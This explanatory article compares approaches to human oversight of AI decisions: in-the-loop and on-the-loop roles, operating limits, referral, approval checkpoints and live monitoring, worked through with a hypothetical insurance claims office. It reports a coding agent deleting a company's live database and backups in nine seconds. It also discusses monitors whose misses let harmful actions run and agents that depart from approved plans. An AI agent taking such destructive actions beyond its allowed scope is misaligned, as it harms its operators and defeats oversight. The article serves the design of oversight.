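# Meaningful human control over AI decisions: how the common approaches compare

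## What it means for a person to control an automated decision

Human control of automated decisions is people's power to limit, check, change or stop what a computer system decides. It matters for decisions about people, such as loans and welfare benefits, and for actions by machines, such as driving a car or running software. Organisations keep a person involved in several ways, and in 2019 Google asked for an evaluation of the common ones. Engineers, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers study the subject under the overlapping names "human in the loop", "human oversight" and "meaningful human control".

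In a hypothetical insurance office, an AI system decides 10,000 claims a day. It reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, then pays in full, pays in part or refuses. The office has twenty reviewers, who are people who check the AI's outputs and have the power to change them. If they split the day's claims evenly and worked eight hours without a break, each would have 500 claims to review, with just under a minute per claim. The insurer tells its customers that its staff are in control. What would it take for that to be true?

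### In the loop and on the loop

The insurer would probably answer that it has a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that computer scientists use the phrase for people whose jobs have little in common, such as a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. They instead sort the jobs by the person's causal role, asking what happens to the decision if the person does nothing.

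By their definition, a human is in the loop when the system can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. They call this role a gate. A human is on the loop when the system decides by default and the person can prevent, change or reverse the result. This role is a switch. One way to apply the test to the insurance office is to send all twenty reviewers home for a day. The reviewers were in the loop if the claims pile up undecided, but if 10,000 answers go out as usual, they were at most on the loop and may have had no role at all.

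The kind of control a person has depends on the decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change but chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and, at the same time, on the loop for routing. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, but a driver who can adjust how readily it brakes still has some influence over this in advance. An insurance reviewer can likewise hold two roles if refusals require a signature while payments are sent automatically.

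Because of cases like the braking one, they divide the on-the-loop role by timing. A person may watch the system live and intervene, read its logs every day or week and correct its later behavior, or set bounds before it acts and revise them as results come in. They require the revision because otherwise everyone who designed a system would count as controlling it. Only the person watching live can change a particular decision as it happens. Someone at the insurer who reviews the past week's refusals every Monday, for example, can improve the decisions made the following week.

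Baum and Laux add a second division, based on how the person thinks. A judge who receives a risk score can reason about the case independently and then weigh the score. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display sees tissue boundaries that are invisible without it, and so has no independent view to compare with the display. Baum and Laux acknowledge that this is a matter of degree and that people can drift from the first situation toward the second. After working with an early-warning system for long enough, a hospital doctor may come to see danger in the patterns it flags. The same could happen to a claims reviewer after a few years of fraud scores, which would make that reviewer's second opinion worth less than it appears.

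*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In robotics, sensors sent signals to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and an engineer could put a person into that loop. A claims decision has no such return path. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them, without expecting them to act. A supplier can therefore advertise a human in the loop when that person only receives a weekly report. The causal definitions answer much of this complaint because they require the supplier to state what happens when the person does nothing. They do not answer all of it, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" 500 times a day without looking still counts as a gate.

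Baum and Laux concede this, and reserve "human oversight", the EU AI Act's term, for someone on the loop who has prepared for the job and can intervene. They also worry about one person holding both roles, because someone who helps to run a process has less distance from it. To address this, they propose either a second person elsewhere in the organisation who examines patterns across many decisions, or software that shows where the first person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

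### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which expresses the demand that a person's role be more than nominal, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces it to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, and reports that it was a major theme of UN talks by May 2014. Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks, with operators who have adequate information, start the attack by a positive action and answer for the outcome. The group later explained that pressing a button on a computer's instruction would not be enough (Article 36, 2015). *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that people were already leaving out "over individual attacks",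 which made it unclear whether they meant control of each attack or of the weapon. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) considers "meaningful" too vague to be useful, since some take it to require a person to pull the trigger and others are content with an engineer who wrote the targeting code. The phrase is still in use, however. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used it in November in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) notes that it has spread to many other fields.

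The same ambiguity arises for the insurer, whose staff might control each claim decision or the system that makes those decisions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer an account that covers both. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They argue that a machine through which people act is part of that process. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

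Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the output would have differed if the facts had differed in a way that matters. They illustrate it with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the insurer's system might have learned that fraudulent claims tend to arrive at night. It would do well on past data, but it would refuse a nurse who files an honest claim after a late shift. A system that tracks the insurer's reasons also responds when those reasons change. If the insurer decides to give everyone in a flooded town the benefit of the doubt, the system starts to decide their claims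 differently.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand what it does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to choose at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail to happen. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders will take care of its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon for lack of training. At the insurer, the supplier's engineers may know that the system misreads handwritten invoices but assume that somebody checks them, while the claims manager, who signs for the results, may never have heard of the problem.

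Neither condition requires anybody to be near the decision, whereas some scholars want an operator to initiate each attack shortly before it happens. An insurer could meet both conditions while nobody looks at most of its 10,000 claims, and could fail both even if someone signed every one. The account is weakest in its use of the word "relevant", because it doesn't specify whose reasons the system must track. They might be the operator's or the legislator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control of it. By the same logic, an insurer that builds its system to underpay customers also has meaningful control, though this does not benefit the customers.

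### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person overseeing the system rather than the system itself. They say the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only with four things: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Suppose an insurer's AI refuses a valid claim for a burst pipe because it misread the policy's start date. A reviewer who lacks any of the four can't be relied on to correct the mistake.

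A reviewer may lack the power to change a decision. For example, she notices a wrong date and clicks "overturn", but the refusal letter went out an hour ago and the click only adds a note to a file that nobody opens. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, as is a stop button that does not work. A real option can also be unusable if the system allows only a fraction of a second to take it.

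Or she has the power but cannot see the facts. Her screen shows the AI's decision and a two-line summary, but the policy itself is in another system. She needs only enough information to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it, and in this case a single date would be enough.

Self-control here means the ability to decide on a course and follow it through. Alcohol, lack of sleep or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The reviewer of the burst pipe claim may already have handled 429 others that day. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) set up a similar task on a small scale in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave people in four small groups 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds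 per answer. Participants often tried to go through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Finally, she may see the error, have the means to fix it, be alert and still let it stand. She may have to write a report for every change she makes, or her bonus may depend on keeping payouts down. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter in a similar position, who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), adds that an operator may leave an output alone for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

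On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An employer therefore cannot use a job description to make a reviewer responsible for a refusal if her "overturn" button does nothing. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The insurer has to count mistakes to find out whether 58 seconds a claim is enough.

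### Errors caught and errors added

The insurer should look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, and that a long period without mishaps then makes them careless. Seeing the output first also does harm, because people then notice the evidence that agrees with it. The EDPS concludes that if someone accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

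Reviewers also sometimes override the AI, replacing its output with another decision, when the output was sound. They do this because they trust their own judgement too much, or to feel needed in the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers both the errors that human intervention adds and those it removes. The wrongful-override rate measures the errors added, as the share of the AI's correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. The catch rate measures the errors removed, as the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct.

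Suppose the insurer's AI gets 500 of its 10,000 daily claims wrong. Reviewers with a catch rate of 40% correct 200 of those errors. If their wrongful-override rate is 2%, they also introduce 190 errors among the 9,500 claims the AI got right. That leaves 490 wrong decisions instead of 500, at the cost of twenty salaries. An office that counted only its catches would report 200 mistakes fixed. Even a 2% wrongful-override rate nearly cancels the benefit of review because it applies to nineteen times as many claims as the catch rate does.

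### Reasons for wanting a person

Both rates concern the reviewer's role in catching errors, but people want a human involved for other reasons too. Drawing on work about weapons, Wilson and colleagues distinguish between problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility.

Respect for those affected is one such reason. Horowitz and Scharre report the argument that some decisions about the use of force are moral judgements that humans ought to make, even if a machine could make them lawfully. A family whose house has burned down might likewise feel that a person ought to decide its insurance claim, and evidence about error rates would not answer that objection.

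Accountability is a separate aim, which is that somebody should have to answer for the decision. Putting a person's name on a form does not ensure this. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. People in that position seem to sense it. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those with one.

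Control also includes a chance for the person affected to object. The customer with the burst pipe knows when her policy began and may have the letter to prove it. Internal checks might never find that letter if nobody asks her for it. Objecting lets her show it to someone who will listen and can change the result.

An arrangement can serve one of these purposes but not another. An analyst who studies 200 old decisions a week and corrects the model may prevent thousands of errors, but the customers it wrongly refused last month hear nothing. A manager whose name is on every letter gives those customers someone to complain to but catches no errors. The purposes can also conflict. If the reviewers caught 30% of errors instead of 40%, they would correct 150 claims a day and introduce errors into 190 others, so the office would make 540 mistakes a day with them and 500 without. The insurer might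 still keep them for respect or accountability, but it could no longer tell customers that they were there to reduce mistakes.

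## Approaches in which a person acts before the decision takes effect

Reviewers who check all 10,000 claims have under a minute for each, but the insurer could instead have them read fewer claims more carefully. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, one reviewer can do 48 a day and all twenty can do 960, a little under a tenth of the total. Five common approaches differ in how they use those readings and in what happens to the claims that nobody reads.

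### Operating limits

An operating limit is a bound that someone sets in advance on what the system may do without human approval. The claims manager might write "never refuse a claim above 5,000 euros without human review". When she writes this rule, she can consult the policy terms and the record of past losses and complaints, but not the individual claims it will apply to. Each time the AI produces a refusal, ordinary software checks the amount of the claim. If it is above 5,000 euros, the software puts the claim in a reviewer's queue; otherwise, it sends the refusal.

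People can set some limits in advance, and these apply without a reviewer. Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* (2019) gives the example of a shop whose system may never deny a low-value return to a customer who has been loyal for five years. Google puts the power to set such limits at the top of its scale of operator control, above the power to reject a single output. It lists expert training and tools for investigating individual cases at the same level, which makes sense because someone who doesn't know how a system fails can't tell where to put the limit.

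The limit stays in place until the manager changes it, and the system keeps deciding everything inside it. After a few years of rising repair costs, a different share of claims will fall within the 5,000-euro limit, so she has to revise it now and then, which takes a few hours. If 100 refusals a day cross the limit, reviewers use 100 of their 960 readings on them.

The limit does not stop errors that fall within it. The AI can wrongly refuse a claim for 4,900 euros. Because the rule covers only refusals, the AI can also pay a fraudulent claim for 50,000 euros, or pay only 200 euros on a claim for 8,000. And if it misreads 6,000 euros as 600, the software treats the claim as small and allows the refusal to take effect. The insurer can prevent this last problem by taking the amount from the customer's form.

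In Australia, Allianz uses an automated system to handle claims for food that spoils during natural disasters and sends every potential rejection to an experienced claims handler, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026). Wrong payments can still get through, but 95% of these food claims are for no more than 500 Australian dollars.

### A person decides with AI advice

In this approach, the AI only recommends. A claims handler opens the file, sees the documents alongside the AI's suggestion and its reasons, and makes the decision herself. She can change anything, and if she does nothing, the claim stays open. According to Allianz, its Insurance Copilot flags factors that an adjuster might miss, and the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Every claim needs a full reading, or perhaps a little less if the tool saves the handler some searching. Twenty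 people could decide about 960 claims a day this way, so the insurer would have to use it only for a minority of cases or hire many more staff.

Much depends on when the person sees the AI's advice, since people who see it first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. For example, if an insurance claims handler's screen opens with "refuse: the damage predates the policy" and the AI's list of relevant documents leaves out a plumber's letter, she may never open that letter.

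The alternative is for the person to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's. Psychologists' standard version is the judge-advisor system, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses in its experiment. The person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a stricter form for accountants. The screen hides the AI's panel until the accountant has entered an estimate, the evidence behind it and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The AI's conclusion then appears, with a link to a source for each claim. Before signing a conclusion, the accountant has to say how far the two agree, which evidence only one of them used, and where their reasoning differs. The record keeps the first estimate next to the final one.

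Keeping the person's first estimate also lets an organisation measure how often the AI's advice helps or harms decisions. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) defines a "counterfactual miss" as a bad decision that the person would have got right without the AI. An insurer that shows its handlers the AI's answer first can't tell which of its bad decisions are counterfactual misses. If it has the handler's first answer on file, it can count these misses, as well as the cases where the advice corrected the handler's mistake.

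Judging first takes the handler longer, because she can't use the AI's answer as a shortcut. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken first estimate can itself anchor her final decision, and they leave open whether the step does more good than harm. Laboratory experiments have tested this. A quicker variant lets her open the advice only when she feels unsure, but it can't help with mistakes she makes when she feels sure. In every variant, an error goes through if she and the AI both make it.

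### Approval of each output

In this approach the AI writes the whole decision, including the letter to the customer, and nothing takes effect until a reviewer approves it. She can also edit or reject the draft, so she formally has the same power as the handler who takes advice. But because the decision is already written, disagreeing with it takes more work than approving it, which takes one click. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes AI agents that prepare an Australian food-spoilage claim for a final human review less than five minutes after the customer files it.

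The draft waits until the reviewer acts, but only as long as the insurer accepts the delay. A manager with a backlog might decide that drafts will go out after 24 hours unless somebody objects. The reviewer's screen would look the same, but she would have moved from in the loop to on the loop, because the system would now decide by default.

Reading all 10,000 claims properly would take 209 reviewers. With twenty, each claim gets 58 seconds, as in the original office. Google observes that checking every recommendation is seldom practical at scale, and mentions two ways to keep reviewers alert: a quota of outputs they must query, and a bounty for each error they find. A quota could also add errors, because reviewers who haven't met it may query claims that have nothing wrong with them.

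Approval is least likely to catch what the draft leaves out. If the AI overlooked a second invoice, the letter will still read well, and 58 seconds is too short to search the file. The reviewer also can't see a pattern across claims. The AI might refuse people from one district twice as often as their neighbours, with a plausible reason each time, and each of the twenty reviewers would see only a few of these refusals.

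### Two independent readings

A person and the AI can instead read the same claim separately, without seeing each other's answers. The person sees none of the AI's other output either, and the claim can't proceed until she answers. Software then compares the two answers. If they agree, the decision takes effect, and if they don't, a rule determines the outcome.

The insurer has to choose a rule for when the two readings disagree. It could pay only when both favour payment, which stops more bad claims but also refuses more good ones. It could pay when either does, which refuses fewer good claims but pays more bad ones. Or it could bring in a second person to break the tie, so that at least one person has chosen each outcome. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses and names this last arrangement. It also points out that an organisation can adjust which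 kind of error a model is more likely to make, which is harder to do with staff.

Suppose that claims can only be paid or refused, that the AI is wrong on 5% of them and each person on 10%, and that their errors are independent. On a day with 10,000 claims, the first person and the AI are both right on 8,550, both wrong on 50, and disagree on 1,400. A second person, who breaks the tie, gets 140 of those 1,400 wrong. Adding the 50 that the first person and the AI both got wrong, the office makes 190 mistakes, compared with 500 if the AI decided alone.

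Nobody rechecks the 50 claims that both the person and the AI got wrong, because agreement closes the case. The number is that low only because their errors are assumed to be independent. If forged invoices that fool the AI also tend to fool people, more errors would pass, up to all 500 of the AI's. For the same reason, Berger and colleagues find that the method helps less the more closely the human and machine answers match.

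This approach takes a lot of staff time. The example needs 11,400 readings a day, nearly twelve times what the office can do, even with a low disagreement rate of 14%. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated the method on ten existing sets of human and AI decisions, and between 22% and 49% of cases went to a tie-breaker. They suggest saving the most experienced staff for that role. They also point out that someone who receives advice has to judge whether the advice is good, whereas an independent reader only has to judge the claim. The method therefore works badly where people are poor at the task itself. Hospitals have tried related arrangements in breast screening.

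### Referral of uncertain or high-stakes cases

With referral, the AI decides most claims alone and passes the rest to a person. The EDPS warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person. In its example, a welfare system that finds a conflict between a claimant's income records and the income they declared should alert an operator and transfer the case.

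A trigger based on high stakes, such as a large sum or an injured claimant, works much like an operating limit. The trigger can also be uncertainty. At Allianz, models compare details such as the invoice date and policy number with the policy data, and uncertain cases go to human experts. In 2025, 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed with no person involved.

An uncertainty trigger usually needs a number, the confidence score. A typical classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, first computes a raw score $z$ for each possible outcome. It then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

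$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores for paying in full, paying in part and refusing are 2, 1 and 0, the results are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The AI's output is "pay in full", with a confidence of 0.67. For a language model that writes out its decision, the confidence could instead be, for example, the probability the model assigned to the words it generated, or a percentage it outputs when prompted.

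None of these numbers is automatically the chance that the decision is right. A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct decisions, so that the AI decides about 900 of 1,000 claims with a score of 0.9 correctly. To check this, the insurer needs past claims that weren't used in training and whose right answers it knows from another source. It groups these claims by score and counts how many the AI decided correctly in each group. If the AI was right on only 780 of the 1,000, it is overconfident, and the insurer can correct for this by treating 0.9 as 0.78. Huang and colleagues would forbid calling a score calibrated without such a test, including an estimate of the test's uncertainty. They say that word probabilities and a model's stated confidence don't meet that standard.

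Besides being calibrated, the scores have to separate likely errors from the rest. An AI that gave every claim a score of 0.95 and was right on 95% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help in choosing which claims to refer. Scores that are calibrated on average can also be wrong for particular groups, for instance too high for handwritten invoices and too low for printed ones.

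The insurer then sets a threshold and refers every claim that scores below it. It can base the threshold on staff capacity, ranking the day's claims by confidence and referring the lowest 960. Or it can use past claims to find the score above which the AI is wrong no more than, say, 1% of the time, and refer everything below that score. If claims double after a storm, the first method lowers the threshold, so some claims that a person would normally have read no longer get a reader. The second method keeps the threshold where it is, and the queue grows. A more complete calculation weighs the consequences of each kind of mistake, and may set a higher threshold for refusals than for payments.

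The reviewer sees only the referred claims, ideally with the reason for referral ("start date unclear"), and can decide them as she likes. If she does nothing, those claims wait while decisions on all the others go out. Reviewing 960 referred claims at ten minutes each takes the office a full day.

According to Google, the weakness of this approach is that reviewers never see the mistakes about which the system is confident. If 300 of the AI's 500 daily errors fall among the 960 referred claims, even flawless reviewers would miss the 200 errors in files that nobody opened, so the catch rate could not exceed 60%. Good calibration doesn't remove these errors, since a well-calibrated system should still be wrong on 2% of the claims it scores at 0.98. If the AI took the burst-pipe customer's start date from a legible copy of somebody else's policy, the score might well be high.

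### Checkpoints for software agents

The claims system produces one output per claim, but a software agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. A software agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Suppose the insurer asks one to clear a backlog of storm claims. It reads policies, writes to repair firms, updates records, sends letters and makes payments. Approving every step would take up a reviewer's whole day, but a reviewer who saw only the final result would be too late to stop a payment.

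For AI agents, operating limits take the form of permission lists. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, and sends any action covered by neither to a person. The insurer might deny changes to bank details, allow the agent to read policies, and have it ask about everything else. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call the permitted range a "behavioral envelope". They want separate software to enforce it, because an instruction in the agent's prompt would rely on the agent to restrain itself.

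A list that treats each action separately can miss a harmful combination. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. An agent allowed to read a customer's medical report and to email repair firms could email the report to a repair firm, a combination the manager never considered. Some of the systems they survey keep a session history to block such combinations.

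When an AI agent can act on its own, a person approves certain actions before they happen instead of approving every output. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), low-risk reads go ahead and are logged, medium-risk operations face an automatic check, and payments, deletions, external messages and permission changes need fresh approval from a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also has three tiers, but in its middle tier the agent acts, notifies the user and offers an undo. That tier covers recoverable actions, among which it includes sending an email. For an insurer, the stricter classification seems right, because a refusal letter can't be taken back once it is sent.

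*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes how an agent pauses for a person's decision. Rules set when the agent must ask, who answers, what that person may do and which channel carries the request. The agent sends the proposed action with its context, waits, and continues according to the answer, which may be to approve, reject or defer. Some platforms also let the person change the action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change details such as a payment amount before the action runs.

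The wording of the request also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* criticises asking only "allow this action?" because the person can't see what authority they are granting. A yes to "use the payments system" might cover one payment or any number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the action, the reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. If nobody answers in time, it recommends that the agent send a reminder, use a safe default or stop. Zhou and Zhang note that an approval can also become outdated. For example, if a manager approves a payment at noon and the customer reports a new bank account at one, the agent may still pay the old account at two.

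Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and Cheng and Cheng suggest using the record of approvals to decide which pauses to drop, since the agent may be able to take an action alone if people always approve it. This is risky, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without looking leaves the same record as one who checked and found nothing wrong. The insurer would need to know that the approved actions were sound before dropping a pause.

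With AI agents, referral takes the form of a set of triggers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as signals that should halt an agent and bring in a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls this person an "approver", whom the agent consults only when it meets a failure, a high-risk state or a condition set beforehand. The paper leaves open how the agent is to recognise a consequential action that nobody specified.

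A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) studies the "plan modes" of coding agents, in which the agent first explores the code without changing it and drafts a list of intended changes. The developer comments, the agent revises, and work starts once the developer authorises the plan. The researchers' own system also lets the developer challenge an assumption directly, edit one phase, or add a test that the finished work must pass. *Osprey* (2025), a system for running particle accelerators, also produces a complete plan before it uses any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

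One careful review of a plan may replace forty interruptions, but it happens before the agent has learned most of the facts. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that agents often depart from their plans, and found that a plan's soundness can depend on things it doesn't mention. One engineer they interviewed had seen a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. At the insurer, "send refusals to the 60 customers without receipts" looks reasonable unless the reviewer knows that half the receipts went to a different mailbox. The insurer can therefore use both checks. A reviewer approves the plan at the start, and the agent pauses before sending the letters so that the reviewer can open a few of the 60 files.

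### The five approaches side by side

The entries describe the claims office, with ten minutes as a full reading.

| Approach | If nobody acts | Time cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The system decides everything inside the limits; claims that cross one wait or get a preset outcome | A few hours to write and revise, plus a reading for each claim sent to a person | Errors inside the limits |
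| Decision with AI advice | The claim stays undecided | About a full reading of every claim, and longer if the person judges first | Evidence that the advice leads the person to overlook; errors that both make |
| Approval of each output | The draft waits | From seconds to a full reading of every claim | Omissions from the draft; patterns across claims |
| Two independent readings | The claim stays undecided | A full reading of every claim, plus another for each disagreement if a person breaks ties | Errors on which the person and the AI agree |
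| Referral | Confident decisions take effect; referred claims wait | A full reading of the referred claims only | Errors that come with high confidence |

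## Approaches in which a person intervenes during or after the decision

Twenty reviewers can read 960 claims properly in a day, so most of the insurer's 10,000 decisions take effect before anyone has read the file. Six common approaches still let people step in while the system is working or correct its mistakes afterwards. They differ in how much harm can happen before a person acts.

### Live monitoring

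In live monitoring, a person watches the system work and can stop it or override a decision. The insurer's AI decides a claim about every three seconds of an eight-hour day, which is too fast for the person to read the claims, so she watches totals on a dashboard. If a software update makes the share of refusals jump from 8% to 30% at ten in the morning, she can halt the letters, which otherwise go out at five.

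Gaube and colleagues divide this work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Each step takes time, and together they have to fit into the time available:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

The time available runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when stepping in would prevent the harm. For the refusal letters, that is seven hours. The person watching might take half an hour to notice the jump, an hour to find that the AI is misreading policy dates, ten minutes to get a manager's agreement and a minute to halt the letters. That would leave more than five hours for delays, such as signs that reach her late or that she has to piece together from several systems.

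A software agent can leave far less time. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Suppose an engineer had been watching the agent's log the whole time. She might need three seconds to notice the delete command, ten to work out that it pointed at customers' data and not at a test copy, two to decide and three to reach the stop button. That adds up to 18 seconds, twice as long as the deletion took. Even if training halved the time she needed for each step, she would finish only as the deletion did. Her chances would be worse than these timings suggest, because a single command did the damage, and stopping an agent doesn't cancel a command it has already sent.

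When a person doesn't have time to complete the steps, the protection can't depend on a human reaction. The company could give the agent a login that can't delete live data, require a person's approval before any deletion, or keep backups where the agent can't reach them. It could also slow the system down or narrow its tasks until a person can keep up. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) raises this option but concedes that it gives up some of the value of using AI. Nuclear engineers use a formal version of this time test. A standard listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, sets time requirements for operators' safety actions and helps determine which actions automatic equipment must perform instead.

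The automatic protection can itself be an AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each action the company's coding agent is about to take and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The classifier is fast enough to check actions before they run, but any harmful action it wrongly passes as harmless goes ahead immediately.

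Much of an agent's work is slow enough for a person to follow, so the person can monitor it instead of approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people new to Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, although the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions the users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

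### On-call help

With on-call help, nobody monitors the system as it works. When it meets a situation it can't handle, it sends a question to a person, who is often far away. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how this works for the company's driverless taxis. For example, a car might reach roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and send a question about which lane is closed. The remote helper can watch live video from the car's cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car detects. She can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

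The car treats all of this as advice and can reject it. This reverses the roles in the claims handler example, where the person decides with advice from an AI. While the car waits for an answer, it keeps assessing the scene and usually finds a way to proceed without help. If it doesn't, and nobody answers, it stays where it is.

A few helpers can serve many cars because they only answer questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles. This staffing level depends on the cars getting stuck at different times. If ten helpers each need a minute per question and five questions arrive every minute, hardly any car waits, but if 200 cars ask at once, the last gets its answer after twenty minutes. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a surge of this kind. Waymo's cars can cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed, but they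 sometimes ask for confirmation first, and so many asked together that a backlog built up, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the cars were blocking one another, which is hard to sort out if helpers treat each car as a separate case.

The same shortage of attention arises when one person looks after several software agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice each agent faces between asking the person and searching for the answer itself. Suppose the insurer's agent needs to know whether a customer has already had a payment for the same roof. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is somewhere in the records, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

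$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%, so asking looks better after each failure. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, since the person may reply while the agent does that work. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order, because answering one question delays the others. In simulations, the average cost of their method was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is optimistic when one person is dealing with a dozen agents.

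On-call help shares the main weakness of referral. A car that is confident about the cones, and wrong, drives on without asking.

### A delay or an undo period

The insurer can also leave some time before a decision becomes final. It can delay the decision's effect, or it can apply the decision at once and provide an undo period in which a person can reverse it. In both cases the decision becomes final if nobody acts.

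The insurer might hold refusal letters for 24 hours but send payments immediately. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to look for mistakes. Software could compare the day's refusals with each other and find, for example, sixty letters that all cite the same wrong start date. The insurer could also tell customers that it intends to refuse their claims and invite them to reply before the letter becomes final. Either way, everyone facing a refusal waits longer for a final decision, including those whose refusals are correct.

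An undo period avoids the wait, but only some actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: somebody has a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A mistaken payment meets the first condition because the insurer knows the old balance. It fails the second if the insurer needs the bank or the customer to return the money, and the third if the customer has already paid the plumber. A refusal letter fails the third as soon as the customer reads it.

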